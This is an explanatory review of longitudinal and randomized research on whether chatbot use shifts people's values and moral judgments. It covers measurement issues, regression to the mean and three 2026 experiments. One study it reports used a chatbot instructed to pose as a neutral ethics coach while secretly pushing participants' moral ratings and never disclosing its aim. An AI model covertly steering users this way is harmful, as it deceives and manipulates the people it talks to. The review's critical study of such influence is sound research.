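# Longitudinal and randomized studies of how AI use changes people's values

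## What counts as a change in values, and how is it measured?

Researchers have studied whether using AI systems, mainly chatbots such as ChatGPT, changes what people care about, and whether any change lasts. Most of the evidence dates from 2024 to 2026. It comes from experiments, in which researchers assign people to different kinds or amounts of AI use, and from surveys in which the same people answer the same questions several times. Few of these studies measure values directly. Most measure opinions, beliefs, loneliness or other related outcomes, so how much they reveal about values depends on how closely those outcomes are tied to values.

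Suppose a woman fills in a values questionnaire on 1 March, talks to a chatbot every day for a month, and fills in the questionnaire again on 1 April. In March she rated helping the people close to her well above personal success, but in April she rates the two about equally. The chatbot may have caused this, but she may also have started a new job in the middle of March, or been in a better mood in April and rated every item higher. To attribute the change to the chatbot, researchers would need a questionnaire that can show whether her priorities really changed, and a study design that can show whether they would have stayed the same without the chatbot.

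### Values and their neighbours

Values are broad goals, such as security, achievement or the welfare of others, that a person carries from one situation to the next. Nearly everyone endorses nearly all of them to some degree, so what distinguishes people is their value priorities: how much importance each goal has relative to the rest. Attitudes, factual beliefs, moral judgments and psychosocial outcomes are different things, and one person's views on the climate can illustrate most of them:

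- Her value priorities include how much caring for nature matters to her next to getting ahead at work.
- Her opposition to a nuclear plant near her town is an attitude, a view for or against a particular thing.
- She holds the factual belief that such plants emit a lot of carbon.
- When she calls it wrong to fly abroad for a weekend, she makes a moral judgment, a verdict on how wrong or acceptable a particular act is.
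- How lonely she felt this week, how many evenings she spent with friends and how upset she would be to lose her chatbot are psychosocial outcomes. This group also covers problematic use, meaning use that she cannot easily control.

Beliefs, attitudes and values can change separately. If a chatbot persuades someone who cares about nature that nuclear plants emit very little carbon, her attitude to a nuclear plant will probably change too, because she still cares about nature as much as before. A researcher who recorded only her attitude would see a large shift and could easily mistake it for a change in values. Loneliness is even less closely tied to values, since a person who sees less of her friends may value friendship as much as she used to, or more.

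People's priorities can also shift without anyone arguing for a position. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) describes someone who has a better-paid job offer in another city and a partner who wants to stay. A chatbot that lists considerations on both sides and recommends nothing may still say more about the career than the relationship, and so change how much weight the person gives each.

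In that example, it matters how long the change lasts. Rahman and colleagues use "value priorities" for the values active during a particular judgment, as distinct from a person's underlying hierarchy of values, which usually changes only over years. Someone who has just spent ten minutes thinking about salaries may rate success higher for the next quarter of an hour. It seems fair to call that a change in priorities, but it isn't what people mean when they worry that AI will alter what humanity cares about. A questionnaire answered only once, straight after a conversation, cannot distinguish a temporary change in priorities from a change in the underlying hierarchy.

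### Schwartz's circle and the PVQ-RR

The standard model of values comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. Some goals conflict. Seeking novelty often requires breaking with custom, and seeking dominance often requires neglecting other people's interests. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) therefore arranges values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. Openness to change (self-direction, stimulation, hedonism) is opposite conservation (conformity, tradition, security). Self-enhancement (power, achievement) is opposite self-transcendence (benevolence, which concerns the people one knows, and universalism, which concerns everyone and nature). The circle is a continuum, so researchers can divide it into as many values as they find useful. Schwartz's original theory had ten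 values, and the refined version has nineteen, which still fall into the same four groups.

Schwartz's circle of values gives a rough check on any claimed change. When an outside variable such as religiosity correlates most positively with one value, its correlations with the others usually decrease steadily in both directions around the circle. If chatbot use made people value achievement more, they would probably also value power somewhat more, and the values on the opposite side of the circle less. An increase in one narrow value with no change in its neighbours looks more like noise.

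Schwartz and his colleagues wrote the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ-RR) to measure the nineteen values. It has 57 items, three for each value. Each item is a one-sentence portrait of a person, like "It is important to her to have a good time", and respondents rate how similar that person is to themselves on a six-point scale from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". The format is based on the idea that people can recognise their values in somebody else even if they have never put them into words.

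The narrow values are hard to measure precisely because each has only three items. Reliability is usually measured with Cronbach's alpha, which runs from 0 to 1 and rises as the items for one value agree more closely. Schwartz reports an average alpha of 0.72 for the nineteen values, with a range from 0.48 to 0.84. In *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021) tested the questionnaire on 53,472 people and found that it measured 15 of the 19 values reliably in the vast majority of cultural groups. In a small experiment, it is safer to analyse the four broad groups of values, as Rahman and colleagues did.

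Raw ratings don't show a person's priorities. If one person rates every portrait 5 and another rates every portrait 3, their priorities are the same, because neither ranks any goal above another. Researchers therefore centre the scores by subtracting each person's mean rating over all the items from each of their value scores. Both people in this example then score zero on every value. Schwartz prefers relative scores because, he argues, values affect behaviour through trade-offs between the values that favour an action and those that count against it.

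Here are the answers of the woman from the opening, reduced to one rating for each broad group, with two possible sets of answers for April.

| | Self-transcendence | Openness to change | Conservation | Self-enhancement | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March, ratings | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| March, centred | +1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| April, good mood: ratings | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| April, good mood: centred | +1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
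| April, success matters more: ratings | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4.5 |
| April, success matters more: centred | +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |

In the good-mood version, every rating rises by a point and her priorities don't change. In the other version, she changes only one rating, but all four centred scores move. Conservation drops by half a point although she rated it 4 both times, because centred scores always sum to roughly zero and a rise in one score means a fall elsewhere. This is right for priorities, which are relative by definition, but the drop doesn't mean she cares less about tradition than she did. Centring would also hide it if a month with a chatbot made people feel more strongly about every goal at once. Rahman and colleagues publish the uncentred means alongside the centred ones for reasons like this.

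Repeating the questionnaire is a problem because people remember their answers. Rahman and colleagues split the 57 items into three blocks of 19, with one item per value in each, so that they could measure each participant three times without repeating an item. In a preliminary study with 100 people, scores from single blocks correlated between 0.88 and 0.97 with scores from the full questionnaire. But average scores differed between blocks by up to 0.37 scale points for openness to change and self-enhancement, about as much as the shifts the team later attributed to chatbots (0.31 to 0.43 points on a related scale). If everyone had answered the blocks in the same order, the different questions alone could have looked like a change in values, so the researchers varied the order across participants and adjusted for the block in their analysis.

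### Moral dilemmas and process dissociation

Several chatbot experiments measure moral judgments instead, often with dilemmas in which harming one person saves several. The answers are ambiguous, because someone who refuses to do the harm may be strongly averse to harming anyone or may not care much about how many people are saved. Researchers distinguish a deontological inclination, which is a tendency to reject harm whatever the outcome, from a utilitarian inclination, which is a tendency to choose whatever leads to the best overall outcome.

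Conway and Gawronski (2013), in *Deontological and utilitarian inclinations in moral decision making*, measured the two inclinations separately using process dissociation, a technique from memory research. They used ten dilemmas, each in two versions. In one version of one dilemma, townspeople are hiding from soldiers who will murder them, and the only way to stop a baby from crying and giving them away is to smother it. In the other version, the soldiers would only force the townspeople into hard labour, so killing the baby no longer produces the better outcome, and both inclinations favour refusing.

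The model works like a small decision tree. With probability U, outcomes decide the answer. If they don't, then with probability D the aversion to harm decides it. If neither does, the person accepts the harm. Let *p* be the share of dilemmas in which she rejects the harm when it does not maximise welfare, and *q* the share in which she rejects it when it does. Then

*p* = U + (1 − U) × D

*q* = (1 − U) × D

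and subtracting the second line from the first gives

U = *p* − *q*

D = *q* / (1 − U).

Christov-Moore, Conway and Iacoboni (2017), in *Deontological Dilemma Response Tendencies and Sensorimotor Representations of Harm to Others*, set out the same formulae and credit them to the 2013 paper, which Conway also co-wrote. Suppose one person rejects harm in 90% of the dilemmas where it does not produce the better outcome and in 60% of those where it does. Her U is 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30, and her D is 0.60 / 0.70, or about 0.86. A second person who rejects harm in 60% of both sets has a U of zero and a D of 0.60. The two answer alike on the classic dilemmas, where harm saves lives, but outcomes make no difference to him, and he is less averse to harm than she is.

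There is decent evidence that U and D measure different things. Conway and Gawronski found that a distracting mental task lowered people's U but not their D, while a manipulation meant to increase empathy raised D but not U. It is less clear what D measures. Ludwig, Reisenzein and Hiemisch (2020), in *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations*, cite evidence that it reflects emotional aversion to harm and other evidence that it also reflects the conscious use of moral rules.

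The method is a weak measure of individuals. Kunnari, Sundvall and Laakasuo (2020), in *Challenges in Process Dissociation Measures for Moral Cognition*, examined answers from 1,010 people and found reliabilities far below accepted standards. They also object that the scoring gives every dilemma equal weight, whether it involves swerving into an old woman or killing the young Hitler, and that U and D cannot be fully independent when the formula for D contains U. A single answer in twenty can also change a score considerably. If the woman above rejected one more harm that would not lead to the best outcome, *p* would rise from 0.90 to 1.00 and her D from 0.86 to 1.00. This matters much less for comparing groups, since such errors can cancel out in an average, and Kunnari and colleagues direct their criticism at scores for individuals. But D is still undefined for anyone who always picks the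 best outcome, because U is then 1 and D becomes zero divided by zero. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, used the battery to test chatbots built to argue for one moral outlook or the other, and had to drop five such people across two experiments.

U and D summarise twenty judgments, so they are broader than an opinion about one case. They are still narrower than values, because all twenty judgments concern causing harm. A rise in U is no evidence about how much a person cares about security, tradition or success.

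### What it means for the chatbot to have caused the change

The effect of a month of chatbot use on the woman's priorities is Y(1) − Y(0), where Y(1) is her score on 1 April after using the chatbot and Y(0) is the score she would have had that day without it. Nobody can observe this difference, because she lived through only one version of the month. Her score from March is a poor substitute for Y(0), because it doesn't reflect the new job and everything else that happened in between.

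Random assignment solves this problem for a group. If a coin flip decides who uses the chatbot, the choice doesn't depend on new jobs, moods or prior values. The two arms (the groups to which a trial assigns people at random) are therefore similar on average in all of these, and in factors nobody thought to measure. The mean April score in the arm without the chatbot then estimates what the other arm's mean would have been without it. Chance differences between the arms remain, but they shrink as the trial grows. When people decide for themselves whether to use a chatbot, there is no guarantee that users and non-users are similar in these ways.

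Most researchers also measure everyone beforehand and compare the changes, which makes the estimate more precise. Suppose the outcome is personal focus, which is the weight a person puts on openness to change and self-enhancement minus the weight on conservation and self-transcendence. If it rises by 0.30 points in the chatbot arm and by 0.10 in the other, the estimated effect is 0.20, because 0.10 of the rise would have happened anyway.

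An effect is measured relative to what the comparison group did. Rahman and colleagues had their control participants read a fixed text written by chatbots, so their experiment estimates the effect of conversation compared with reading, not the effect of using AI compared with not using it. Lyu and colleagues compared a rule-minded chatbot with an outcome-minded one in their first experiment and added a group without a chatbot only in their second.

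### Three designs and two yardsticks

Single-session experiments with a follow-up are the cheapest way to apply this logic. Participants answer the questionnaire, talk to a chatbot for perhaps ten minutes or an hour, answer again, and return days or weeks later to be measured once more. The researcher controls what the chatbot does and knows when the exposure ended, but a single arranged conversation is very different from habitual use.

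An exposure trial randomly assigns people to different kinds or amounts of AI use over days or weeks, such as different chatbots or different numbers of minutes per day. This is closer to ordinary life, but researchers have less control. Over a month, some people will skip their sessions, and some who should abstain will use a chatbot anyway.

Panel studies survey the same people in repeated rounds, or waves, and record how much AI each person chooses to use, without assigning anyone to use it. The example of the woman with two questionnaires is in effect a panel study with two waves and one participant. Panel studies can run for years and track the AI use people want, but heavy users may have differed from everyone else before they first used a chatbot.

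To compare results across different scales, researchers convert them to an effect size d, the difference between two means divided by a standard deviation (the typical spread of scores between people). If personal focus has a standard deviation of 0.80 points, the effect of 0.20 above gives d = 0.25. With bell-shaped scores, the average person in the chatbot arm would be at about the 60th percentile of the control arm. The size of d also depends on which standard deviation a paper uses. Some papers divide by the spread of each person's change instead, which makes the same shift look almost 60% larger when the two measurements correlate at 0.8.

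The retention ratio measures how much of an effect lasts. It is the effect at follow-up divided by the effect right after exposure. In Lyu and colleagues' first experiment, users of the two chatbots differed in deontological inclination by d = 0.90 right after the conversations and by d = 0.53 two weeks later, a retention ratio of 0.59. For utilitarian inclination, the difference fell from d = 0.98 to d = 0.73, a ratio of 0.74.

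The ratio is only as reliable as the estimate of the initial effect, which is its denominator. With 100 people in each arm, chance alone can easily produce a d of 0.1 or more, so if d falls from 0.10 to 0.08, the resulting ratio of 0.8 is almost meaningless. The ratio also applies only to the interval over which it was measured. A ratio of 0.59 after two weeks is equally consistent with a shift that has already settled and will last for years and with one that keeps shrinking at the same rate, leaving about an eighth of the initial effect after eight weeks.

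## How much do people's values move without AI?

People's answers to a values questionnaire vary from month to month even when little has happened to them, and their values shift over the years as they grow up or change jobs. Psychologists have also spent decades trying to change values on purpose, with essays, films and unflattering feedback. Both kinds of research give a baseline for studies of AI. If half an hour of essay writing shifted values as much as a month of chatbot use, the shift after chatbot use would not show that AI has a special effect.

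### Stability over weeks and years

*The Dual Route to Value Change* (Bardi and Goodwin, 2011) distinguishes two kinds of stability in values. Mean-level stability means that the average importance of a value in a group stays the same. Rank-order stability means that the people who cared about it more than others still do. If every pupil in a school rates achievement half a point higher by the summer, the mean rises but the order doesn't change. If half the pupils go up by half a point and the other half go down by as much, the mean stays the same although everybody has changed. A trial that compared only group means could therefore miss the effect of a chatbot that pushed different users in opposite directions.

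The usual measure of rank-order stability is the test-retest correlation, the correlation between the same people's scores on two occasions. It is 1 if everyone keeps exactly the same relative position and 0 if the first score gives no information about the second. Russo, Danioni and colleagues (2022), in *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks*, describe stability from young adulthood onwards as moderate to high. Measurement error accounts for some of the distance from 1. In the simplest model,

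observed correlation = true correlation × reliability

where reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. With Schwartz's alphas for the PVQ-RR as a rough stand-in for reliability, the retest correlation would be only about 0.48 for the worst-measured value and 0.84 for the best, even if nobody's values moved at all. Bardi and Goodwin give a similar warning about Schwartz's older questionnaire, where universalism may look more stable than tradition simply because its items agree more closely.

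Measurement error also makes individuals appear to change. If scores have the same spread on both occasions and correlate at *r*, then

standard deviation of the changes = standard deviation of the scores × √(2(1 − *r*)).

With *r* = 0.72, Schwartz's average alpha, measurement error alone produces score changes with a standard deviation of about 0.75 (in units of the standard deviation of scores). Roughly a third of people's scores would move by more than that, in either direction, without any change in their values. Two questionnaires from one person therefore provide little evidence of whether that person's values changed, but averages are less noisy. With 100 people in each arm, the standard error of the difference in average change is about 0.11 standard deviations, so a trial of that size has a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations.

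### Growing up, new jobs and national shocks

Values change most in adolescence. Russo and colleagues cite a longitudinal study of Israeli adolescents in which self-enhancement and openness to change tended to rise while self-transcendence and conservation fell. Hofmann-Towfigh (2007), one of the studies that Bardi and Goodwin review, found that over a single school year adolescents in Germany came to value power and achievement more, and benevolence and universalism less. A school that introduced chatbots in September and surveyed its pupils again in June might well see the same pattern even if the chatbots had no effect.

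In adults, life events seem to change values more than age does. *The Structure of Intraindividual Value Change* (Bardi, Lee and colleagues, 2009) followed members of the general population in Australia for two years. The more life-changing events people had been through, the more their values had changed, and age was only a marginal predictor after accounting for those events. Work can also change values slowly. Kohn and Schooler (1982) found that employees whose jobs required them to direct their own work had become more self-directed in outlook ten years later.

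The causes of such changes are harder to identify. Krishnan (2008) followed students through MBA programmes in two studies and found that self-enhancement rose and self-transcendence fell. The programmes may have caused this, or the people who enrol in them may have been changing in that direction anyway. Bardi, Buchanan and colleagues (2014), in *Value Stability and Change during Self-Chosen Life Transitions*, call these two possibilities socialisation and self-selection.

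The values of whole populations can shift too. Verkasalo and colleagues (2006) compared matched groups of Finnish pupils and students from before and after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and found that the later groups valued security more and stimulation less. The groups were made up of different people, so the comparison is weaker than one that follows individuals. Change can also be gradual. *Stability and Change in American Value Priorities, 1968-1981* reports that equality lost more importance among Americans in those years than any other value.

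### Temporary salience and lasting reordering

A brief experience can temporarily change the priorities someone reports on a questionnaire by making a value come to mind easily, without reordering her underlying values.

Even the language of a questionnaire can change the values people report. Ralston, Cunniff and Gustafson (1995) gave Schwartz's older survey to Chinese participants who were fluent in English. Those who answered in English gave more priority to individualistic values than those who answered in Chinese. It is more plausible that each language brings different associations to mind than that bilingual people change their values whenever they switch languages.

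Bardi and Goodwin explain why lasting change is rarer. They treat values as central schemas, mental frameworks people use to interpret events. People remember what fits their schemas and forget or reinterpret what doesn't. They also seldom think about their values, so they seldom question them. Change can begin automatically, when a cue such as a language activates a value, or through effort, when something makes a person reconsider what matters to her. Either way, Bardi and Goodwin expect the change after a single event to be temporary, because the old schemas remain and take over again in daily life. For the change to last, the same cue or challenge usually has to recur and push in the same direction, as it does for someone who moves to a new country. They allow that a single occasion may be enough if it leads to a lot of thought and the person connects the value to many situations in her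 own life, for instance in a long discussion.

They also expect direct persuasion to cause little value change, because people resist it, and do so more strongly for values than for attitudes. In experiments by Maio and Olson (1998), asking people to analyse their reasons for holding a value was enough to change how important they said it was. Later work found no such change in people who already had good arguments for the value.

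Salience and reordering predict different results at follow-up. If the value was only salient, the effect should fade once the cue is gone and the person has turned to other things, and return when the cue does. The retention ratio would then be near zero after a few weeks, however large the initial effect. If the person's priorities have been reordered, the effect should still be there weeks later, in a different setting and without a reminder. Brief cues can also shift the whole circle of values as Schwartz's theory predicts, so that pattern doesn't prove reordering. The shift that Rahman and colleagues found after chatbot conversations had almost gone by the next task, which fits salience better.

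A follow-up can mislead about whether an effect lasted. Returning to the same laboratory to answer the same questions may remind participants of the earlier session and revive an effect that had disappeared from their daily lives. If a change does persist, something else may have reinforced it in the meantime.

### Rokeach's self-confrontation experiments

The best-known attempt to produce lasting change began in 1966 at Michigan State University, where the psychologist Milton Rokeach and his colleagues looked for effects on values, attitudes and behaviour that lasted many months. In his method, value self-confrontation, students ranked a list of values by importance, and the experimenter then gave them an unflattering interpretation of their ranking. Brown (1972), in *Attitude Change and Values*, tested a version in which the experimenter said that students who ranked freedom high and equality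 low wanted freedom for themselves but cared less about it for others. Rokeach expected such students to become dissatisfied with themselves and to rank equality higher to match how they wanted to see themselves.

Bardi and Goodwin say that many studies have verified the effect, but it isn't obvious which part of the procedure causes it. Students see their own ranking and how their peers ranked the same values, and they hear the experimenter's interpretation. To compare these parts, McLellan, in a dissertation at Michigan State, randomly assigned people to one of four versions of the treatment or to a control treatment. Participants completed measures of values and racial attitudes three weeks before the session and again four weeks after it.

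The students may have changed their rankings to please the experimenter (a demand effect), since telling them that their low ranking of equality looked selfish made it plain which answer he preferred. A long delay partly answers this objection because the wish to please should weaken over the months, although students may still remember the lesson when they see the two words again. Rokeach's own data also provide some evidence against it. According to Bardi and Goodwin, students changed just as much whether or not they found the information valid or accepted the interpretation of their values, while mere compliance would probably have been stronger among those who accepted it. But this result is also a problem for Rokeach's explanation, because it is unclear why an interpretation that a student rejects should make her dissatisfied with herself. Bardi and Goodwin conclude that automatic processes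 must play some part.

The method can move values in different directions, at least when people believe that their peers share the values being promoted. On Rokeach's account, a student should rank equality higher because doing so makes her feel better about herself, and it would be much harder to persuade her to rank it lower. Maio and colleagues (2009) tested a modified procedure with four arms, one for each broad group of values. Participants saw an invented ranking in which their peers put the target values first, read a short essay in favour of those values and wrote down why their peers might hold them. Overall, the target values gained importance and the opposite ones lost it. The experiment measured only immediate effects.

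Rokeach later tested his ideas on television. *The great American values test* (Ball-Rokeach, Rokeach and Grube, 1984) reports a 1979 field experiment on whether a broadcast could influence beliefs and behaviour. The programme lasted half an hour, and a 1984 conference listing describes it as a "made-for-research TV movie" (American Association for Public Opinion Research, 2024). Television is closer than a laboratory session to how people encounter AI, but viewers choose whether to watch, so a fair comparison has to count everyone who could have seen the programme, including those who switched it off.

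### What later experiments achieved

*Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks*, a review by Russo and colleagues, covers 25 experiments based on Schwartz's theory, from 14 articles published between 1998 and 2019. The samples ranged from 4 to 276 people, mostly women and undergraduates. The effect sizes reported in the articles were mostly small to medium.

| Task | Change right after the task | Later measurement |
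|---|---|---|
| Looking at ten pictures of Western or of Chinese culture | Personal-focused values up after Western pictures, *d* = 0.40; social-focused values up after Chinese ones, *d* = 0.43 | None |
| Watching scenes from the film *Into the Wild* | Universalism up, *d* = 0.40; conservation down, *d* = 0.53 | None |
| Writing arguments about equality, with an essay against it to read and rebut | Equality rated higher than in the control group, *d* = 0.57 | None |
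| Thirty minutes of reading and writing about helping others | Self-transcendence up, *d* = 0.53 | Four weeks, *d* = 0.43 |
| Imagining how it would feel to realise each value | Values in general rated higher | Three months; the rise lasted for three values |

An effect of about 0.4 or 0.5 immediately after a short task is therefore ordinary. Rahman and colleagues' chatbots produced effects of 0.37 to 0.51, about the same as those produced by a set of pictures or some film scenes. The true figures may be lower because, as Russo and colleagues acknowledge, journals are less likely to publish experiments that find no effect.

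Only two of the 25 experiments included a delayed measurement. One of them is in *Convincing Yourself to Care About Others* (Arieli, Grant and Sagiv, 2014), which tested a half-hour intervention. Participants read evidence that helping others is beneficial and common, ticked off helpful things they had done, described one, and wrote an essay to persuade a panel that benevolence matters. The control group did similar exercises about whether personality can change. Participants in the intervention came to value benevolence more in both the United States and Israel, and those in Israel also became more willing to volunteer. In a third experiment, the increase in benevolence was still present after four weeks.

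The ratio of 0.43 to 0.53, which is 0.81, is not a reliable estimate of how much of the effect remains, because the two figures come from different experiments and Russo and colleagues classify the one with the delay as having no measurement right after the task. The groups were also small. The three experiments had 142 participants in total, or about 24 per arm if the arms were equal in size. A simple comparison of two groups of 24 has a margin of error of more than half a standard deviation, though measuring everyone beforehand narrows it. The result shows that a single session can have an effect after a month, but it gives only a rough idea of how much of the effect remains.

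Arieli and colleagues also present their study as an answer to a common criticism of earlier methods, since it changed values without fictitious feedback or information about social norms. Avoiding fictitious feedback is an improvement on Maio's use of invented peers, and participants didn't have to hear anything unflattering about themselves, as Rokeach's did. The claim about social norms is less convincing because, according to Russo and colleagues, the reading material gave the percentage of people who help others.

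The other delayed measurement comes from Hirose's experiment in Japan, the last row of the table. After three months, only protection of the environment, social justice and social order were still rated higher. A few values can remain higher by chance when a study tests many separately, but Russo and colleagues suggest that political debate in Japan at the time kept justice and order in people's minds. If so, the experiment started a change that outside events maintained, much as Bardi and Goodwin's theory would predict.

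Interventions can also change values they were not designed to change. Russo et al. gave 84 Italian high-school students four web-based tasks that promoted helping others during the pandemic, and compared them with 56 who did not do the tasks. Self-transcendence did not rise, but conservation did. The researchers suggest this was because helping others at that time largely meant following rules and keeping people safe.

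Hardly any of this research tests prolonged exposure, which daily chatbot use would involve. The longest study in the review followed four people sealed in a simulated space habitat for 180 days and found by far the largest changes, including a fall in universalism of *d* = 1.82. Russo and colleagues interpret this as evidence that lasting new situations change values more than brief tasks do, which agrees with Bardi and Goodwin's view that repetition matters. But four people are far too few to establish this, and their situation differed from ordinary life in much more than its duration.

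## Do conversations with a chatbot shift values, and for how long?

Three experiments from 2026 tested people before a conversation with a chatbot, right after it, and again later. In two of them, the change lasted at least two weeks. In the third, it had almost disappeared before the end of a session of about half an hour. Only the third measured value priorities. The other two measured moral judgments, and their follow-ups used the same cases that participants had discussed with the chatbot.

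### Chatbots that argue from rules or from outcomes

Lyu and colleagues set up two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, one that reasoned from moral rules and one that reasoned from consequences. Participants first answered the 20 process-dissociation dilemmas, which give separate scores for deontological inclination (aversion to harm) and utilitarian inclination (concern for outcomes). A week later, the researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the chatbots. Participants discussed all 20 dilemmas with it, averaging about two and a half exchanges on each, and gave a verdict right after each discussion. Two weeks after that, they answered the same dilemmas on their own. Of the 160 people recruited, 34 missed at least one wave, and the analysis covers 124.

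These are the average scores, in standardised units:

| | First wave | With the chatbot | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological inclination, rule-minded chatbot | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Deontological inclination, outcome-minded chatbot | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Gap between the arms | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Utilitarian inclination, outcome-minded chatbot | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Utilitarian inclination, rule-minded chatbot | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
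| Gap between the arms | −0.06 | 0.94 | 0.77 |

Each chatbot raised the inclination it argued for and had little effect on the other. The retention ratios are 0.59 for deontological and 0.74 for utilitarian inclination when calculated from effect sizes, and 0.58 and 0.82 when calculated from the raw gaps in the table. The utilitarian ratio is lower when calculated from effect sizes because utilitarian scores were more spread out at the last wave, and a larger spread makes *d* smaller for the same gap. Both ratios are rough because each arm had about 60 people. The deontological effect at follow-up (*d* = 0.53), for example, has a margin of error of about ±0.36.

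Influence on deontological inclination declined by 0.23, and influence on utilitarian inclination by 0.16. Lyu and colleagues conclude that the first fades slightly and the second is stable, because only the first decline was statistically significant, but the difference of 0.07 between the declines could easily be chance. The deontological gap narrowed partly because people in the other arm became somewhat more averse to harm.

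The measurement right after exposure is also a questionable starting point for a retention ratio. Participants gave their first verdicts on the same survey page as the chatbot, just after reading its arguments, and gave their later verdicts alone. Some of the drop may therefore come from losing the chatbot's help rather than from forgetting over two weeks. If they had answered alone an hour after the conversations, the initial effect might have been smaller and the retention ratio higher.

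The second experiment, with 274 Americans, included a group that answered the dilemmas without a chatbot, so each chatbot's effect could be measured separately. Compared with that group, users of the rule-minded chatbot scored higher on deontological inclination (*d* = 0.77) and lower on utilitarian inclination (*d* = 0.75). Users of the outcome-minded chatbot scored higher on utilitarian inclination (*d* = 0.67), with no clear difference in deontological inclination. This experiment had no follow-up, so the only evidence that the shifts last comes from comparing the two chatbots with each other.

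### Did the dilemmas change people's politics?

In the second experiment, participants also rated, on seven-point scales, how much they agreed with 11 new policies and how likely they were to vote for them. The policies included a right to abortion, compulsory vaccination, restrictions on gun ownership and the torture of terrorists. Lyu and colleagues report that the rule-minded chatbot raised deontological inclination, which in turn lowered agreement with ten of the policies and willingness to vote for all 11. They found no such effects for the outcome-minded chatbot.

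It would be remarkable if talking about smothering babies and swerving cars changed people's views on vaccination. But the reported numbers are indirect effects, which are the product of two estimates. For abortion, the calculation is approximately

effect of the chatbot on deontological inclination × association between that inclination and support = 0.63 × (−0.83) = −0.52.

Random assignment supports the first number. The second is a correlation among participants and may have other causes. For instance, religious people may be both more averse to harm in dilemmas and more opposed to abortion. If so, using a chatbot to make someone more averse to harm would not necessarily change their view of abortion. Comparing average support between the arms would be more convincing because it would rely only on random assignment.

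The pattern across policies is also odd, since it combines less support for gun control with less support for torture. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people with a stronger deontological inclination avoid actively endorsing anything that might violate a moral value, and therefore prefer existing policy. That is plausible, but all 11 items proposed new policies. If half had proposed repealing an existing policy, the researchers could have tested whether participants were defending the status quo or had become more inclined to disagree.

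### Steering people without telling them

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot that hid its aim. The study recruited 54 young adults through the University of Hong Kong and excluded one for incomplete data. Each participant read eight short descriptions of questionable behaviour, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly or a teacher hitting a pupil's hand with a ruler. Participants rated how immoral each act was from 1 to 9, and how much punishment it deserved on a similar scale.

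For each of eight events, participants gave a rating, talked to a chatbot for five minutes, and then rated the event again. In four of the conversations, the chatbot discussed the event and tried to change the rating. If the participant had rated the event above 5, the chatbot brought up mitigating factors, such as pressure on the person or consequences that could be undone. If the rating was below 5, it emphasised harm and neglected duties. If the rating was exactly 5, it picked a direction at random. Its instructions described it as a neutral "ethics dialogue coach" and told it never to reveal which way it was pushing the rating. The other four conversations were controls about something harmless, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. Between 14 and 16 days later, 47 of the participants rated all eight events again online.

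Ratings moved in the direction the chatbot intended. Where it argued for leniency, the average among the 47 fell from 7.48 to 6.98 in the session and to 6.81 at follow-up. Where it argued for strictness, as it did with only 26 of them, the average rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then to 4.67. Ratings of the control events hardly changed in the session. Teng and colleagues conclude that five-minute conversations changed core moral values and that the effect strengthened over two weeks.

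### Regression to the mean

The chatbot pushed high ratings down and low ratings up. Regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme first scores to be less extreme when measured again, moves ratings in the same directions without any chatbot. Someone who rates an act 8 may disapprove of it strongly, but she may also have misread a word or been in a severe mood. A second rating repeats the disapproval but not necessarily the accident. If ratings have the same spread on both occasions and correlate at *r*, then

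expected second rating = mean + *r* × (first rating − mean).

Teng and colleagues report an average first rating of 6.06. If that mean is rounded to 6 and ratings two weeks apart correlate at 0.7, a first rating of 7.5 would fall by 0.45, to 6 + 0.7 × 1.5 = 7.05, even if nobody discussed the event. A first rating of 3.2 would rise by 0.84.

Researchers have made this mistake before, in a popular type of conformity experiment where people rate faces, see how a group supposedly rated them, and rate them again later. The supposed group rating can be much lower than a participant's own only if the participant's first rating was high. Yu and Chen (2015), in *The need to control for regression to the mean in social psychology studies*, repeated such an experiment with 13 students and 280 faces, but never showed the students the group ratings that the computer had chosen. When the students rated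 the faces again half an hour later, the standard analysis still found that they had "conformed" to the ratings they never saw. The effect disappeared when the researchers compared only faces with similar first ratings.

Regression toward the mean and real influence can both change people's ratings. Schnuerch, Schnuerch and Gibbons (2015), in *Assessing and correcting for regression toward the mean in deviance-induced social conformity*, randomly assigned 54 women either to see the group's ratings of faces or only to rate the faces twice. Ratings moved towards the group's in both arms, but more among the women who saw them. The researchers then used the control arm to estimate how much a rating changes from each starting point without seeing the group's, and subtracted that from the changes in the other arm.

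Teng and colleagues' main comparison lacks this protection, because their control events included both high and low first ratings. If high ratings fall and low ones rise, the controls' average can stay the same while individual ratings regress toward the mean. Their overall persuasion index has the same flaw. For the discussed events, movement in the chatbot's direction counts as positive, so regression always adds to the index. But for the control events, rises count as positive and falls as negative, so they partly cancel out.

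The researchers addressed this problem in a supplementary analysis that split the control events into those rated above 5 and those rated below 5. In the five minutes between the first two ratings, neither group of controls changed significantly, while the discussed events did. This is good evidence that the immediate effect was more than regression to the mean. Ratings may have regressed little because people remembered the number they had just given.

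The follow-up results are less clear. Between the second rating and the follow-up, ratings of the high-rated control events fell significantly, while ratings of the events the chatbot had defended stayed about the same. Teng and colleagues take this as proof that the persuasion lasted, but the difference between the discussed events and comparable controls also shrank. If the chatbot lowered a rating from 7.48 to 6.98 and its influence then disappeared completely, the rating would be 7.04 at the follow-up, because regression to the mean would have lowered the original 7.48 by that much anyway, as in the example above. The rating would therefore appear to have stayed almost where the chatbot left it.

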